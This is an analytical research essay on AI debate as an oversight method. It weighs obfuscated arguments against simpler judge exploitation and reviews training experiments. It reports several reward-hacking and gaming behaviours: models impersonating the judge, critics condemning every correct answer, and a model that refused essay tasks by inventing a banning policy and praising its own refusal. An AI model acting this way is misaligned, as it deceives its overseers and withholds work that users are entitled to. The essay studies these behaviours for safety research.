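Barnes praised the technical work in a comment on the same post, but didn't think it should change anyone's mind much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that break questions into parts. Irving agreed. Barnes later added that she didn't think prover-estimator debate solved the examples in the post where she and Christiano first described the problem. The difficulty in those examples was telling obfuscated arguments from honest ones that are just as long and fragile, and the protocol still rejects both when they are too unstable.

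Her objection holds if we apply the protocol to an honest version of the 1,024-step argument. Every claim rests on two subclaims that must both be true, so ρ is 2. With ten rounds, training would need on the order of 2^10 debates, about as many as the argument has steps. The corrected definition of stability doesn't exclude such an argument, but the protocol no longer saves much work.

Jacob Pfau, who worked on the safety case with Buhl, asked Barnes why the result shouldn't count as a significant update. He suggested that many people who worried about obfuscation may not have realised that it need only lose us some true answers. Barnes seems right about the original problem in its strict sense, but Pfau's point matters more for predicting what debaters will learn. Obfuscation earns no reward if Bob learns to give sensible probabilities, though it can still earn reward under the older rules,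 where Bob has to find the flaw.

How much we lose by giving up unstable arguments depends on whether honest debaters can usually find stable ones. Barnes suggested that the honest side in her physics debates may have used the wrong tactics, and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence. She also thought it plausible that her method for building obfuscated arguments doesn't work for every claim. Pfau offered a harder case, in which the debaters argue about whether a textbook's proof uses a particular theorem, and they can see the proof but the judge can't. The debaters would have to appeal to what makes a proof natural, and it isn't clear what would count as independent evidence for that.

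Relying on independent evidence also leaves room for the judge to err. Brown-Cohen and Irving ask whether a person who sees three pieces of evidence can tell if they are independent. If three studies share the same faulty dataset and the judge counts them as independent, an argument can look stable even though one mistake would undermine it.

### Evasion, ambiguity and distraction

Some ways of winning are harder to classify because the result depends on how much opportunity the debaters have to explain themselves. Evasion is fairly close to judge exploitation. In one of the physics debates that Barnes and colleagues describe, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if an iceberg's density varied within it. The dishonest debater pretended not to understand, then asked a new question to regain control of the discussion. The honest debater knew what to question,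 but the judge struggled to keep track of which questions were still unanswered.

A debater can also mislead with claims that are all true. Barnes and Christiano responded by letting the debaters argue about which answer a set of claims supports. The judge can then rule on the faulty inference as a separate step.

A debater can use ambiguity either to exploit a judge's error or to hide a flaw. In the physics debates, a dishonest debater used "the iceberg" in two senses. The honest debater could see the trick, and the judge could have understood it with enough explanation, but the limit of 250 characters per argument left too little room to explain it.

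Now suppose Alice describes a stage of a huge computation in a few words that could fit exponentially many states. Bob can't tell which half of her argument to attack, because she hasn't settled on what she means. Cross-examination, in which Bob questions earlier copies of Alice, makes her commit to one meaning or contradict herself. Once she commits, an able opponent can locate the error. The same questions wouldn't help against an obfuscated argument, whose steps can all be precise.

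Raising an objection can also take less effort than answering it. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, study this in a mathematical model where debaters take turns revealing true facts and the judge will hear only a limited number of them. Some facts reveal an unlikely problem with the correct answer, and another, equally unlikely fact would fix it. When the dishonest debater reveals the problem, the judge's confidence in the correct answer drops to zero, and the honest debater has to spend a turn revealing the fix. In a harsher version, each problem takes several facts to fix.

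If each side has ten turns and every problem needs four replies, three problems leave the honest debater two replies short. That debater knows every reply and the judge would accept them all, so debate should work according to the table at the start of this section. Debate fails because the judge stops listening before hearing them all. The judge also mistakenly treats the facts as if nobody had chosen them to mislead.

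Kovařík and Carey consider a further debate about whether a debater is arguing fairly, but warn that this could be harder to judge than the original question. They separately discuss biased judges and the possibility that a debater finds a "bug" in a human judge. More time would help an honest debater who needs more replies, but would not remove a judge's bias.

### Planted flaws and long arguments

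A commenter called Gurkenglas asked Irving what would happen if Alice knew where the flaw was and Bob didn't. For instance, she could secretly multiply two large primes and claim that the product has no factors. The judge would recognise a factor if Bob produced one, but Bob couldn't find one, even if he were as able as Alice. The argument still isn't obfuscated in the strict sense, because Alice knows what is wrong with it.

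Irving replied that the method assumes two similar models, and that Alice shouldn't be able to hide things from Bob if he can see her reasoning or the context she worked from. In this example, he could read the primes in her notes. If Alice were a much stronger or very different model, Irving expected her to find arguments that Bob couldn't counter. Her notes also wouldn't help Bob with an obfuscated argument, since they wouldn't show where the flaw is.

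A long argument can both exhaust the judge and hide a flaw from the opponent. Suppose a judge reads all 1,024 steps and accepts a false conclusion. Bob may have named the false step, but the judge lost track of his objection among the others. Or Bob may have been able to say only that something was wrong somewhere. To tell these cases apart, an experimenter could show a fresh judge only the step that Bob disputes and what each debater says about it. This would help Bob only if he had named the right step. A length limit could help in both cases, because a shorter argument is easier to read and to search, so an improvement after such a limit wouldn't show which problem the debaters had.

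## Which observations would favour one explanation over the other?

The worry that debaters will learn obfuscated arguments combines three claims:

- Existence: for the questions that matter, models could build arguments whose flaw an equally able opponent can't find.
- Discovery: training would lead models to such arguments.
- Payoff: under the debate rules in use, these arguments would win.

If any of the three is false, debaters won't learn to win this way. Buhl and colleagues ask similar questions separately in their safety case: whether models with realistic computing power could play the debate game well, whether training would get them there, and whether obfuscation would be a winning strategy.

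Reward hacking is almost no evidence about whether obfuscated arguments exist. When a judge accepts a solution whose last sum is wrong, we learn only that the judge missed the error, not whether anyone could have written an argument for the same answer with a flaw that nobody can find. To support the claim that such arguments exist, someone has to write some and have capable people or models search them for flaws. Barnes and Christiano wrote some for their physics problems, and they also point to incorrect proofs that people believed for years. Those proofs show that a flaw can escape experts for a long time, but people who believe a proof have less reason to search it than an opponent who knows that its conclusion is false.

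Reward hacking is weak evidence that a debater would gain from obfuscation, since a hacked judge clearly rewards some wrong answers. The gain depends more on what the judge does when Bob says that there is a mistake somewhere but can't say where. In the older protocols, according to Buhl and colleagues, a dishonest debater can use this situation to force a draw, which is better than losing with a lie but worse than winning with the truth. In prover-estimator debate, Alice gains nothing on average. If the judge reads both sides and votes, as in the experiments by Kenton and colleagues, no rule covers the case, and the result depends on how the judge tends to vote.

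Reward hacking is most relevant to whether debaters would discover obfuscated arguments, because it shows that reinforcement learning can find ways to score that the designers didn't want. But some of these ways are much closer than others to what a model already does. A model that makes arithmetic slips only has to keep making the ones that the judge overlooks, whereas obfuscating requires it to choose a series of unpredictable claims and fit them into an argument that sounds natural. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how evaluations of language models fail, warns against pooling different kinds of reward hacking into one rate, because exploiting a learned reward, gaming visible tests and tampering with the test environment are distinct mechanisms. So how often models edit their own tests is a poor guide to how often they would build an obfuscated argument with a thousand steps.

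Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 60% chance that obfuscated arguments exist for the questions that matter, a 70% chance that they would win if they exist, and a 70% chance that training would find them if they exist and would win. The chance that all three claims hold is 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 0.3. If reports of reward hacking then convinced us that training finds every winning strategy, that chance would rise only to 0.42. Raising it further would require evidence that obfuscated arguments exist or that they would win if they do.

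### How much an observation should change our minds

An observation can fit a hypothesis perfectly and still be no reason to believe it, because it may fit the alternative just as well. The likelihood ratio measures this. Call the observation O, and let H be the hypothesis that debaters will come to win with obfuscated arguments under a given set of rules. Then

likelihood ratio = P(O if H is true) / P(O if H is false).

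A ratio above 1 favours H, and a ratio below 1 counts against it. If the ratio is close to 1, the observation should hardly change our minds, however alarming it is in its own right. To update, we turn the probability of H into odds and multiply:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio.

This table uses illustrative numbers for 1,000 hypothetical training projects. Debaters will learn to obfuscate in 300 of them, so H starts with a probability of 0.30.

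| Probability of O if H is true | Probability of O if H is false | Likelihood ratio | Projects with O where H is true | Projects with O where H is false | Probability of H after O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.06 | 285 of 300 | 630 of 700 | 0.31 |
| 0.50 | 0.10 | 5 | 150 of 300 | 70 of 700 | 0.68 |
| 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.29 | 60 of 300 | 490 of 700 | 0.11 |

The top row roughly describes a report that a model has learned to fool its judge. We would expect such a report from nearly every project, whether its debaters obfuscate or only exploit the judge's errors. Of the 1,000 projects, 915 would produce the report, and 285 of those involve obfuscation, so the report raises the probability of obfuscation from 0.30 to 0.31. The observation in the middle row is rare in projects without obfuscation, so it rules out most of them.

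It's a mistake to become a bit more worried about obfuscation with every new report of a hacked judge, because the reports aren't independent. If they were, and each had a likelihood ratio of 1.06, twenty of them would raise the probability of obfuscation from 0.30 to about 0.56. But they mostly have the same cause, which is that reinforcement learning finds the errors of a judge that doesn't change. Once we are confident of that, we expect the next report whether or not debaters will ever obfuscate, so its likelihood ratio is almost exactly 1.

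### Sorting what training runs report

Researchers usually track the reward, the accuracy of the answers and how often the judge accepts wrong ones during training. Fewer record whether anyone could find the flaws in the debaters' arguments.

| Group | Observation | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Compatible with either | Reward rises while accuracy falls | Any way of winning with wrong answers produces this pattern |
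| Compatible with either | The judge accepts more wrong answers | The judge may be misreading flaws in plain view, or the opponent may be unable to find them |
| Compatible with either | Long answers win | Length can impress or tire a judge, and it can also hide a flaw |
| Favours obfuscation | Opponents know that an answer is wrong but name the wrong step | This is what a flaw that neither side can locate looks like, and a biased judge wouldn't cause it |
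| Favours obfuscation | Failures grow with the size of the argument while the judge stays accurate on single steps | The search gets harder, and the judge's ability to assess a step does not change |
| Disfavours obfuscation | Flaws stay easy to locate after designers remove the cheap exploits and training continues | If hiding flaws paid and training could find out how, flaws should become harder to locate |

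Accuracy may fall or stay flat for reasons unrelated to the judge. When Wang repeated the training but rewarded correct answers instead, the smaller of the two models still made no detectable gain.

A judge's acceptance of wrong answers is more informative if we know what the judge could have done without the argument. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), a judge that had been accepting many wrong answers rejected almost all of them once it had to commit to its own answer first. That judge could solve the problems, so the wrong answers only needed to sway a judge that looked at them before thinking, and didn't need a flaw that nobody could find. This is good evidence about how those answers won, but much weaker evidence about questions the judge can't answer alone, which are the ones debate is meant for.

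Long answers are probably the easiest of these observations to misread, because an obfuscated argument has to be long, but a long argument can also win for other reasons. Kenton and colleagues found that critics without a word limit could win because the judge preferred long text, and in Kovařík and Carey's model a debater can win by raising problems that take too long to answer. Nobody has trouble finding a flaw in either case. A short winning argument is more informative than a long one, since it can't be obfuscated.

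### When an opponent names the wrong step

Suppose Bob rightly says that Alice's answer is wrong, but he objects to a step that is correct. Before counting this as a sign of obfuscation, we need to know three things about Bob.

Bob, the critic, has to know that the answer is wrong. His public objections are poor evidence of this, because critics are rewarded for objecting and may object to everything. In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, the critic rarely conceded by late in training. A better measure is to ask Bob for private verdicts on a mixture of right and wrong answers, with no reward for persuading the judge. If he calls 90% of the wrong answers wrong, but also 85% of the right ones, he can barely tell them apart.

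Bob, the critic, also has to be trying to find the real flaw. If the judge is easily swayed by complaints about notation, a critic who wants to win will complain about notation, even if he has noticed that the fourth line is false. In a transcript, this looks the same as failing to find the flaw, but the critic is exploiting the judge. An experimenter can separate the two by asking Bob for the false step and rewarding him only if he identifies it correctly.

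Finally, the reason Bob does badly has to involve the argument. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports that language models struggled to find the first mistake in students' solutions even when they had a correct solution to compare against. Those solutions were far too short to be obfuscated. The models did better when given a corrected version that kept the student's approach, so at least part of their difficulty was matching one line of reasoning to another. If a stronger search using about the same amount of compute finds the flaw, Bob failed because of ordinary weakness.

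We also need to know how well a checker would do by guessing. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), which tests models that check other models' reasoning, compares each checker with a hypothetical one that reports errors equally often but picks the step at random. In a second analysis, the paper also counts answers that are one step off as correct, because people could often defend either of two neighbouring steps as the first error. This makes random guesses succeed more often. If an argument has ten steps and the flaw is equally likely to be in any of them, a random guess is exactly right 10% of the time and within one step 28% of the time. A score of 30% would therefore be well above chance if only exact answers counted, but about the same as chance if answers one step off counted too.

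How much the observation favours obfuscation depends heavily on these controls. The middle row of the illustrative table uses rates of 50% for projects with obfuscation and 10% for those without. If weak critics and critics who play to the judge would produce the same observation in 40% of the projects without obfuscation, the ratio falls from 5 to 1.25, and the probability of obfuscation rises only from 0.30 to 0.35.

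### When failures grow with size

If an argument has one false step, a judge who checks 20 steps at random will find it 40% of the time when the argument has 50 steps, but only about 2% of the time when it has 1,024. So if debaters are using obfuscated arguments, longer arguments should fool the judge more often, provided the judge checks the same number of steps.

Nearly every other kind of failure also gets worse with length, including the judge's own small doubts and mistakes. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), agents using software tools exploited flaws in their tests more often when a task had more steps, even though no opponent was searching an argument for errors.

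This is why the table includes the condition that the judge stays accurate on single steps. That accuracy should be measured on the false steps in the arguments that won, rather than averaged over all steps. If one step in 100 is false, a judge who approves everything is right 99% of the time and never catches the flaw. An experimenter would have to identify the false steps, perhaps by planting them or using an answer key for every line, and show each one to a fresh judge along with a few true steps for comparison. If the judge rejects a false step on its own but accepts the long argument that contains it, the judge's understanding of that step isn't the problem.

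The judge may still have failed to follow the argument. We can test this by comparing debates where Bob names the false step with debates where he only knows that there is one. If a judge reading long arguments does well when Bob names the step and badly when he can't, the problem is that Bob couldn't find the step. If the judge does badly in both cases, the arguments are too long for the judge to follow, and obfuscation isn't needed to explain the result.

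### When flaws stay easy to find

Suppose designers fix the judge's known weaknesses and keep training, and the debaters still win with some wrong answers. If a critic as able as the debaters can point to the mistake in nearly all of those answers, this counts against obfuscation, because the debaters had both a reason to hide the flaws in their arguments and time to learn how.

The absence of obfuscated arguments is evidence against obfuscation only if the debaters had the opportunity to make them. Wang's models answered school word problems in a few lines of arithmetic. Training could not produce a thousand-step argument on such problems, so easy-to-find flaws are about equally likely whether or not debaters would obfuscate on a bigger task. The same is true if the designers removed the easy exploits by tightly limiting the length of Alice's argument, because the limit would also prevent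 obfuscation. A fairer test would correct the judge's errors and let Alice's arguments be as long as before.

If the critic also improves during training, flaws may seem as easy to find at the end as at the start, even though the debater has become better at hiding them. Giving arguments from different stages of training to one unchanged critic would show whether this had happened. It's also useful to pair each stage's arguments with the critic from that stage, to see whether a critic as able as the debater can still find the flaws.

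### How an easy exploit can mask obfuscation

Training strengthens behaviour that earns more reward than the model's other attempts, so it will do little to strengthen clever arguments if a simple trick already wins nearly every time.

The arithmetic is simple in one common method. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution*, have a model write a group of answers to the same question, then compare each answer with the group's average:

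advantage = reward for the answer − average reward in the group.

The larger an answer's advantage, meaning its score minus the group's average, the more strongly training pushes the model toward that answer. Suppose seven answers in a group of eight use a simple trick and score 0.98 each, while the eighth is an obfuscated argument and scores 1.00. The average is 0.9825, so the obfuscated argument has an advantage of only 0.0175. If the designers then teach the judge to recognise the trick, and the seven answers score 0.20 instead, the average falls to 0.30. The obfuscated argument's advantage rises to 0.70, which is 40 times as large.

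Some versions of the method soften this effect. Wang's version divides the advantage by the spread of rewards in the group, which magnifies small differences. But if the judge gives every answer in the group full marks, there is no difference to magnify, and the model learns nothing from those answers. A model that has learned to win with short, confident answers will also rarely write a long argument, so training has few chances to reward one.

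The same may be true of people, since obfuscation had less to add in Barnes and Christiano's debates without formal rules.

Researchers can also overlook an obfuscated argument that did appear. Kenton and colleagues measured accuracy by checking final answers, as most such experiments do. That measure doesn't distinguish wrong answers the judge accepted because of an obfuscated argument from those it accepted for other reasons.

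So failing to see obfuscation in an ordinary training run should reassure us very little. Suppose that in 95% of the projects where debaters would eventually obfuscate, we would see no obfuscation because they used an easy exploit first. In projects where they wouldn't eventually obfuscate, we would never see it. Seeing no obfuscation then lowers the probability that debaters would eventually obfuscate from 0.30 to about 0.29. In the bottom row of the illustrative table, where the easy exploits are gone and the debaters had the opportunity to obfuscate, it fell to 0.11.

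Getting rid of the easy exploits may take a long time. Dai and colleagues use one model to find ways to game a scoring guide and then repair the guide, but they stop after two repairs even if the adversary can still win. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026), Liu, Mou and colleagues found that models trained in simulated systems of rules moved on to other, often subtler, loopholes as each one was closed. *Research update: RL on Debate Games shows Proposal Accuracy uplift alongside Judge Hacking* (2026) leaves open whether patching the rules of debate will make them robust or turn into a game of "whack-a-mole".

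If masking by easier exploits can explain every run without obfuscated arguments, no result could count against the worry that debaters will use them. People who hold this worry would need to say in advance which exploits must be removed, and how long training must then continue, before they would expect obfuscated arguments to appear. A run in which an easier exploit was still available should leave them about as worried as before.

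Masking also affects when obfuscation would matter. As long as debaters can win with an easier trick, that trick corrupts the training, and fixing the judge is more urgent than preventing obfuscation. Obfuscated arguments would become a practical problem only as judges improved, which is also when people would have the most reason to trust the judges.

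## What do models learn when trained against a judge with no opponent?

In many reports of models fooling judges, the judge scores one model's answers and no opponent argues back, which is a simpler setup than debate. Kenton and colleagues trained a model this way as a baseline for their debate experiments, using the same kind of problems and the same judge.

### Persuasion in place of mathematics

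The model in training was comparable to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the frozen judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students. The judge could solve about two thirds of them on its own. The model began slightly below that level and soon passed it, so for most of the training a weaker model was grading a stronger one. The judge read each written solution but not the model's private reasoning or the correct answer.

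Accuracy on problems kept out of training peaked at about 73% and then declined, while the reward kept rising. A model rewarded for correct answers instead reached about 77%. Kenton and colleagues also measured the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. It fell steadily. Gao, Schulman and Hilton described a similar pattern in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), in which training against an imperfect score first helps and then hurts.

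Much of what the model learned had little to do with mathematics. It wrote in an authoritative tone, relied heavily on shortcuts, and sometimes declared that the problem was flawed. It also inserted comments as if from the judge or an opponent called Bob, who took no part in these runs. This impersonation appeared about 90% of the time when training was 30% complete, and almost always by the time training was 60% complete.

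The judge's checking got worse too. Its written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500, and it began repeating the model's steps and accepting claims the model hadn't justified. The judge was frozen, so the change must have come from the solutions it was reading. When the team weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words, the model learned more quickly to exploit it.

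One of the accepted wrong answers shows the kind of flaw the judge missed. In the problem, a boss puts letters 1 to 9, in that order, on top of a secretary's pile during the day, and the secretary types whichever letter is on top. At lunch, a colleague learns only that the secretary has already typed letter 8. The task is to count the possible typing orders for the afternoon.

The model counted 2⁷ = 128 possible piles, because any of letters 1 to 7 might still be waiting. It assumed that letter 9 would then arrive and that the secretary would type it first, so each pile gave exactly one order. It then added a long series of approving remarks from an imaginary Bob and an imaginary judge, and gave 128 as its answer.

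The mistake is the assumption about letter 9. The secretary may have typed it before lunch, or it may arrive when the secretary has already typed some of the other letters. Suppose only letter 5 is left from the first seven. The afternoon's typing could then be 5 alone, 9 followed by 5, or 5 followed by 9, which is three orders instead of one. In general, k remaining letters allow k + 2 orders, so the total is

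Σ C(7, k) × (k + 2) = 704, summed over k from 0 to 7,

where C(7, k) is the number of ways to choose which k letters remain. This matches the answer in *1988 AIME Problem 15*. The judge approved 128 anyway. At one point it even described letter 9 as being typed last, the opposite of what the model had written, without noticing the disagreement.

An opponent could have refuted this solution with the example of letter 5. Nobody did, so we don't know whether the judge would have accepted the refutation. If the judge would have accepted it, debate should catch this flaw. If not, this is judge exploitation that debate wouldn't fix. Either way, the solution isn't an obfuscated argument, because it is short and states its false assumption openly.

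Kenton and colleagues picked this transcript as an illustration, and say they don't fully understand which behaviours drove the decline. Another of their experiments is weak evidence that hidden flaws weren't the main problem. They told the model to write its solution in short numbered steps, which should make mistakes easier to spot, but accuracy peaked lower than in the ordinary baseline and later fell faster. However, they didn't study those solutions closely, and suspect the formatting rules left the model with less capacity for mathematics.

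### Ordinary mistakes in school mathematics

Wang gives a more systematic account of the errors that judges accept. Wang trained two very small models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on school word problems that take a few lines to solve. The judges had between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters, and there were twelve pairings of model and judge. The judge read a problem and a solution, then answered yes or no to whether the final answer was correct, without writing any reasoning. The reward increased with the judge's probability of answering yes.

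The table gives results for half of the pairings, before training and after 150 training steps, on 200 problems that the models had not trained on. Sizes are in billions of parameters.

| Judge | Model in training | Answers that were correct | Answers the judge accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, 1 | 0.5 | 33% → 2% | 62% → 100% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 | 0.5 | 33% → 9% | 68% → 100% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 | 0.5 | 33% → 25% | 57% → 91% |
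| Llama 3.1, 8 | 0.5 | 33% → 30% | 60% → 88% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 | 0.5 | 33% → 33% | 47% → 58% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 | 1.5 | 61% → 61% | 66% → 78% |

Average accuracy never rose by more than four percentage points in any of the twelve pairings, while acceptance rose in all eleven where Wang recorded it. The judge seems to be the reason accuracy didn't rise more, at least for the larger model, because that model's accuracy rose by about five points when Wang rewarded correct answers instead.

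The strongest of these judges accepted the following answer from the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. How many did they draw altogether? The model's solution has three calculations:

1. Peter drew 5 + 3 = 8 pictures.
2. Quincy drew 8 + 20 = 28 pictures.
3. Together they drew 5 + 8 + 28 = 31 pictures.

The first two lines are right, but in the third, 5 + 8 + 28 is 41, not 31. Peter and Quincy alone drew 36 pictures, so a reader can see that 31 is too low without doing the whole sum. The judge still gave this answer a reward of 0.82 out of 1.

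Anyone who checks the third line finds the flaw. Language models are often poor at finding mistakes, so a model as small as this one might still overlook it. That would be due to the model's limited ability, since an argument with three calculations can't be too large to search. The judge could probably have recognised the error if an opponent had quoted the line, although Wang didn't test this.

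The example is fairly typical. Wang took 20 accepted answers from each of eleven pairings, all marked wrong by the automatic grader, and had an AI agent classify the first error in each:

| First error | Number of answers |
|---|---|
| Wrong plan, such as a missing step or the wrong operation | 127 |
| Wrong arithmetic | 54 |
| A number or relation misread from the problem | 28 |
| No error: the grader misread a correct answer | 5 |
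| Disputable: the answer fits a plain reading of the problem | 4 |
| Other | 2 |

The agent had to find an error before it could classify it, so this exercise is the closest these experiments come to testing whether the flaws could be found. The agent found a mistake of one of the three main kinds in 209 of the 220 answers. Finding mistakes was easier for the agent than it would be for an opponent in a debate, because the agent was a much stronger model than those that wrote the answers and could compare them with the answer key. But the solutions were short enough for an opponent to go through every line.

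Two other findings support this. An obfuscated argument needs length, yet in all eleven of these pairings the accepted wrong answers were shorter on average than the rejected ones. Judges also differed widely in how often they accepted wrong answers. Late in training, a Qwen judge with 7 billion parameters accepted 47% of the smaller model's wrong answers, a Llama judge with 8 billion accepted 76%, and an OLMo judge with 7 billion accepted 89%. We would expect such differences if each judge has its own weaknesses. If the flaws had been impossible to find, judges of similar size should have done about equally badly.

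The models already made mistakes like these before training, and training mostly made them more common and more acceptable to the judge. Before training, the smaller model wrote two wrong solutions to a problem about city populations, and a 3-billion-parameter judge accepted one. After 22 training steps, its solution to the same problem included the line "3 * 2000 - 500 = 550" (the correct result is 5,500), and the judge scored it higher than either earlier solution.

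Even short strings that contain no argument can fool some model judges, as Wang notes from earlier work, and these strings have no flawed step to hide.

### Could the judge have known better?

Wang's judges had to give a verdict immediately, so we can't tell what they would have noticed with more thought. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* provides some evidence on this. In its main experiment, a model with 4 billion parameters answered school mathematics problems, judged its own answers, and was then trained to prefer the ones it had accepted. It had to answer without extended reasoning, which kept its accuracy low. After two rounds, it accepted 94% of its answers, up from 72%, but still got only about 20% right.

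That gap of 74 percentage points is striking, but it doesn't mean that the errors were subtle. Let a be the share of answers that are correct, f the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and m the share of correct answers that it rejects. The judge accepts a(1 − m) + (1 − a)f of all answers, so

acceptance − accuracy = (1 − a)f − am ≤ 1 − a.

If the judge accepts nearly everything, a model that is right 20% of the time can therefore produce a gap of up to 80 points, even if its mistakes are crude. When the model could reason at length and was right about 84% of the time, the gap was only about 9 points.

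The wrong answers also fooled judges that weren't used in training. The share that a Llama judge accepted rose from 48% to 57%, and the share that a Gemma judge accepted rose from 76% to 92%. Even when three judges from different model families had to agree, they accepted 55%. Someone worried about obfuscated arguments might see this as a sign that the flaws had become hard for anyone to find.

The test from the previous section, in which the judge had to commit to its own answer first, makes that unlikely. When the judge was only told to solve the problem itself before scoring, it still accepted 72% of the wrong answers. Making it write down its answer before any comparison cut this to 1.2%, even though it could still see the other answer. The judge could solve 93% of these problems on its own.

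A judge that calculates 41 and sees a solution that gives 31 can reject it without knowing which line is wrong. Finding the wrong line hardly matters for a three-line solution, but it would be the central difficulty in a thousand-step argument. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* also shows that how well the remedy works depends on the judge's ability. On programming problems, committing to an answer first helped the larger judges but not one with 1.7 billion parameters, whose own solutions were mostly wrong.

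The programming experiment involved no training. A model wrote 16 programs for each problem, and the judge picked the one it rated highest. With only one program per problem, the judge's acceptance rate exceeded the true success rate by 20 percentage points. With 16, the gap was 59 points, although the chosen programs worked about as often as with one. So a judge can reward many wrong answers without any model learning a strategy, as long as someone generates enough answers and keeps the ones the judge rates highest.

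### When the trick fools a stronger judge

The best reason to expect something cleverer comes from tasks with no answer key. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small models to follow general instructions, such as requests for essays. They used scores from a larger model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, in place of correct answers. They taught smaller judges to imitate those scores, trained the small models against these judges, and then checked whether the larger model also scored the results highly.

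Some of the small judges gave a score immediately, and others reasoned in writing first. Models trained against the immediate judges eventually earned nearly full marks from them, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell. Using larger immediate judges delayed this but didn't prevent it. The reasoning judges had learned from gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning. Models trained against them scored well with both those judges and gpt-oss-120b, so the training looked like a success.

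When Liu and colleagues read the outputs of one of these models, they found that it had stopped doing the tasks. When asked for a 350-word essay on habits that lead to success, it refused, claimed that a policy banned such writing, and added a note praising its own refusal. It made up a policy to suit each request. All 100 outputs they inspected followed this strategy. The strategy also worked on a public benchmark with a different judge, GPT-4.1, which preferred the model's creative writing outputs to those of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time.

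Anyone who reads that output can see that it contains no essay, and an opponent could point this out in a sentence. Yet the judge, gpt-oss-120b, failed to detect the trick even after Liu and colleagues rewrote its instructions several times, including a version aimed at this specific trick. This is the section's most convincing example of a judge that misses a flaw even with help. It's not conclusive, because a general warning is weaker than an opponent's objection to a particular answer. But if the judge would also ignore the objection, adding an opponent wouldn't solve the problem, even though the flaw isn't hidden.

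The result does lend some support to the idea that training can discover elaborate strategies. The scores gpt-oss-120b gave the models rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 training steps and then much faster, which suggests that the models had found a new strategy. A fairly small model had learned a multi-part routine that fooled much stronger judges.

However, the model could reuse this routine for almost any request. The same is true of impersonating the judge. Kenton and colleagues found that learning to convince a judge carried over to new problems more easily than learning mathematics did, and they suggest this is because a judge's errors may be similar across questions. An obfuscated argument can't be reused this way, because each new question needs its own set of relevant claims that neither debater can settle. A model rewarded for one such argument therefore learns less about how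 to build the next.

### What the missing opponent leaves unknown

In all of these runs, a wrong answer only had to get past the judge. Nobody asked a second model to name the false step, so an error's survival doesn't show that it was hard to find, and in the cases we can inspect, the errors were easy to find.

The models also had little reason to hide anything. The answer of 31 pictures scored 0.82 with its mistake visible, so hiding the mistake could have added at most 0.18. The judge's own checking does discourage visible errors somewhat, but the model that Kenton and colleagues trained got around this by producing solutions that the judge checked less carefully.

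The absence of obfuscated arguments is even less reassuring here than in a debate, because no opponent was looking for flaws. A more useful clue is that the judge stayed reliable for longer when Kenton and colleagues added a trained critic. This suggests that a critic could find many of the flaws that the unopposed model learned to exploit.

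## What do debaters do when both sides are trained?

A critic can expose a proposer's mistakes, but it also has an incentive to fool the judge. In the main debate experiments of 2026, the critic came to exploit the judge more obviously than the proposer did, often by attacking correct answers.

In these experiments, the proposer chooses its own answer. Radhakrishnan (2023) and Arnesen and colleagues (2024) had earlier trained debaters on multiple-choice questions about a text. Kenton and colleagues point out that those debaters had to argue for a wrong answer half the time, so the results couldn't show whether debate leads a model to give better answers.

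### A critic that condemned every answer

Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), who worried that patching debate's rules might turn into "whack-a-mole", trained one model, Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct, as both proposer and critic. The questions were the harder ones from MATH, a collection of competition problems. The judge was the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B or, in some runs, a copy of the Qwen model. In the shorter version, the proposer wrote a solution and the critic responded once. In the longer version, the proposer then replied and the critic spoke again, so the critic had the last word in both.

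The proposer's accuracy rose in every run. With the Llama judge, both versions of debate did better than training without a critic and worse than training on the correct answers. With the Qwen judge, which could already tell right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly, all the methods did about equally well. These results come from a single random seed, and the team had put more effort into the debate prompts than the baseline prompts.

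Meanwhile, in the longer debates, the Llama judge's accuracy fell sharply after about 50 training steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct proposals. The Qwen judge changed in the same direction, but more slowly and less severely.

The transcripts show why. The critic had learned to condemn every proposal in harsh, emotional language as incomplete or short of a proper proof. In the longer debates, it first agreed that the proposal seemed correct, then denounced it in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer answer. Wells and colleagues call these objections spurious critiques and blame the rules, which never reward the critic for honesty and always let it speak last.

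Proposals improved even while the judge was rejecting so many good ones. This can happen because training compares each proposal with others for the same question. Suppose four correct proposals score 0.20 each and four wrong ones score 0.05 each. The average is 0.125, so training pushes the model toward the correct proposals even though all eight scores are low. Training would stop favoring correct proposals if the critic became so persuasive that they scored the same as wrong ones.

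Kenton and colleagues add that the Qwen model had nearly mastered these problems before training, and they think this is why Wells and colleagues limited its reasoning to 768 tokens. The runs are therefore better evidence of how a critic can win than of how much a strong proposer can learn from debate.

### What the critic did under a word limit

Kenton and colleagues used harder problems and a stronger model, and their critic had to keep its critiques short. Accuracy on held-out problems peaked at about 74.7% with a critic, compared with 72.6% without one and 77.3% when the model trained on correct answers. Debate thus recovered

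(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 45%

of the gap. The size of this gain is less certain than the published statistics suggest, because they treat repeated attempts at the same question as independent. The more useful result is that accuracy stayed near its peak, whereas without a critic it declined. This matters because, on tasks without an answer key, nobody would know when to stop training.

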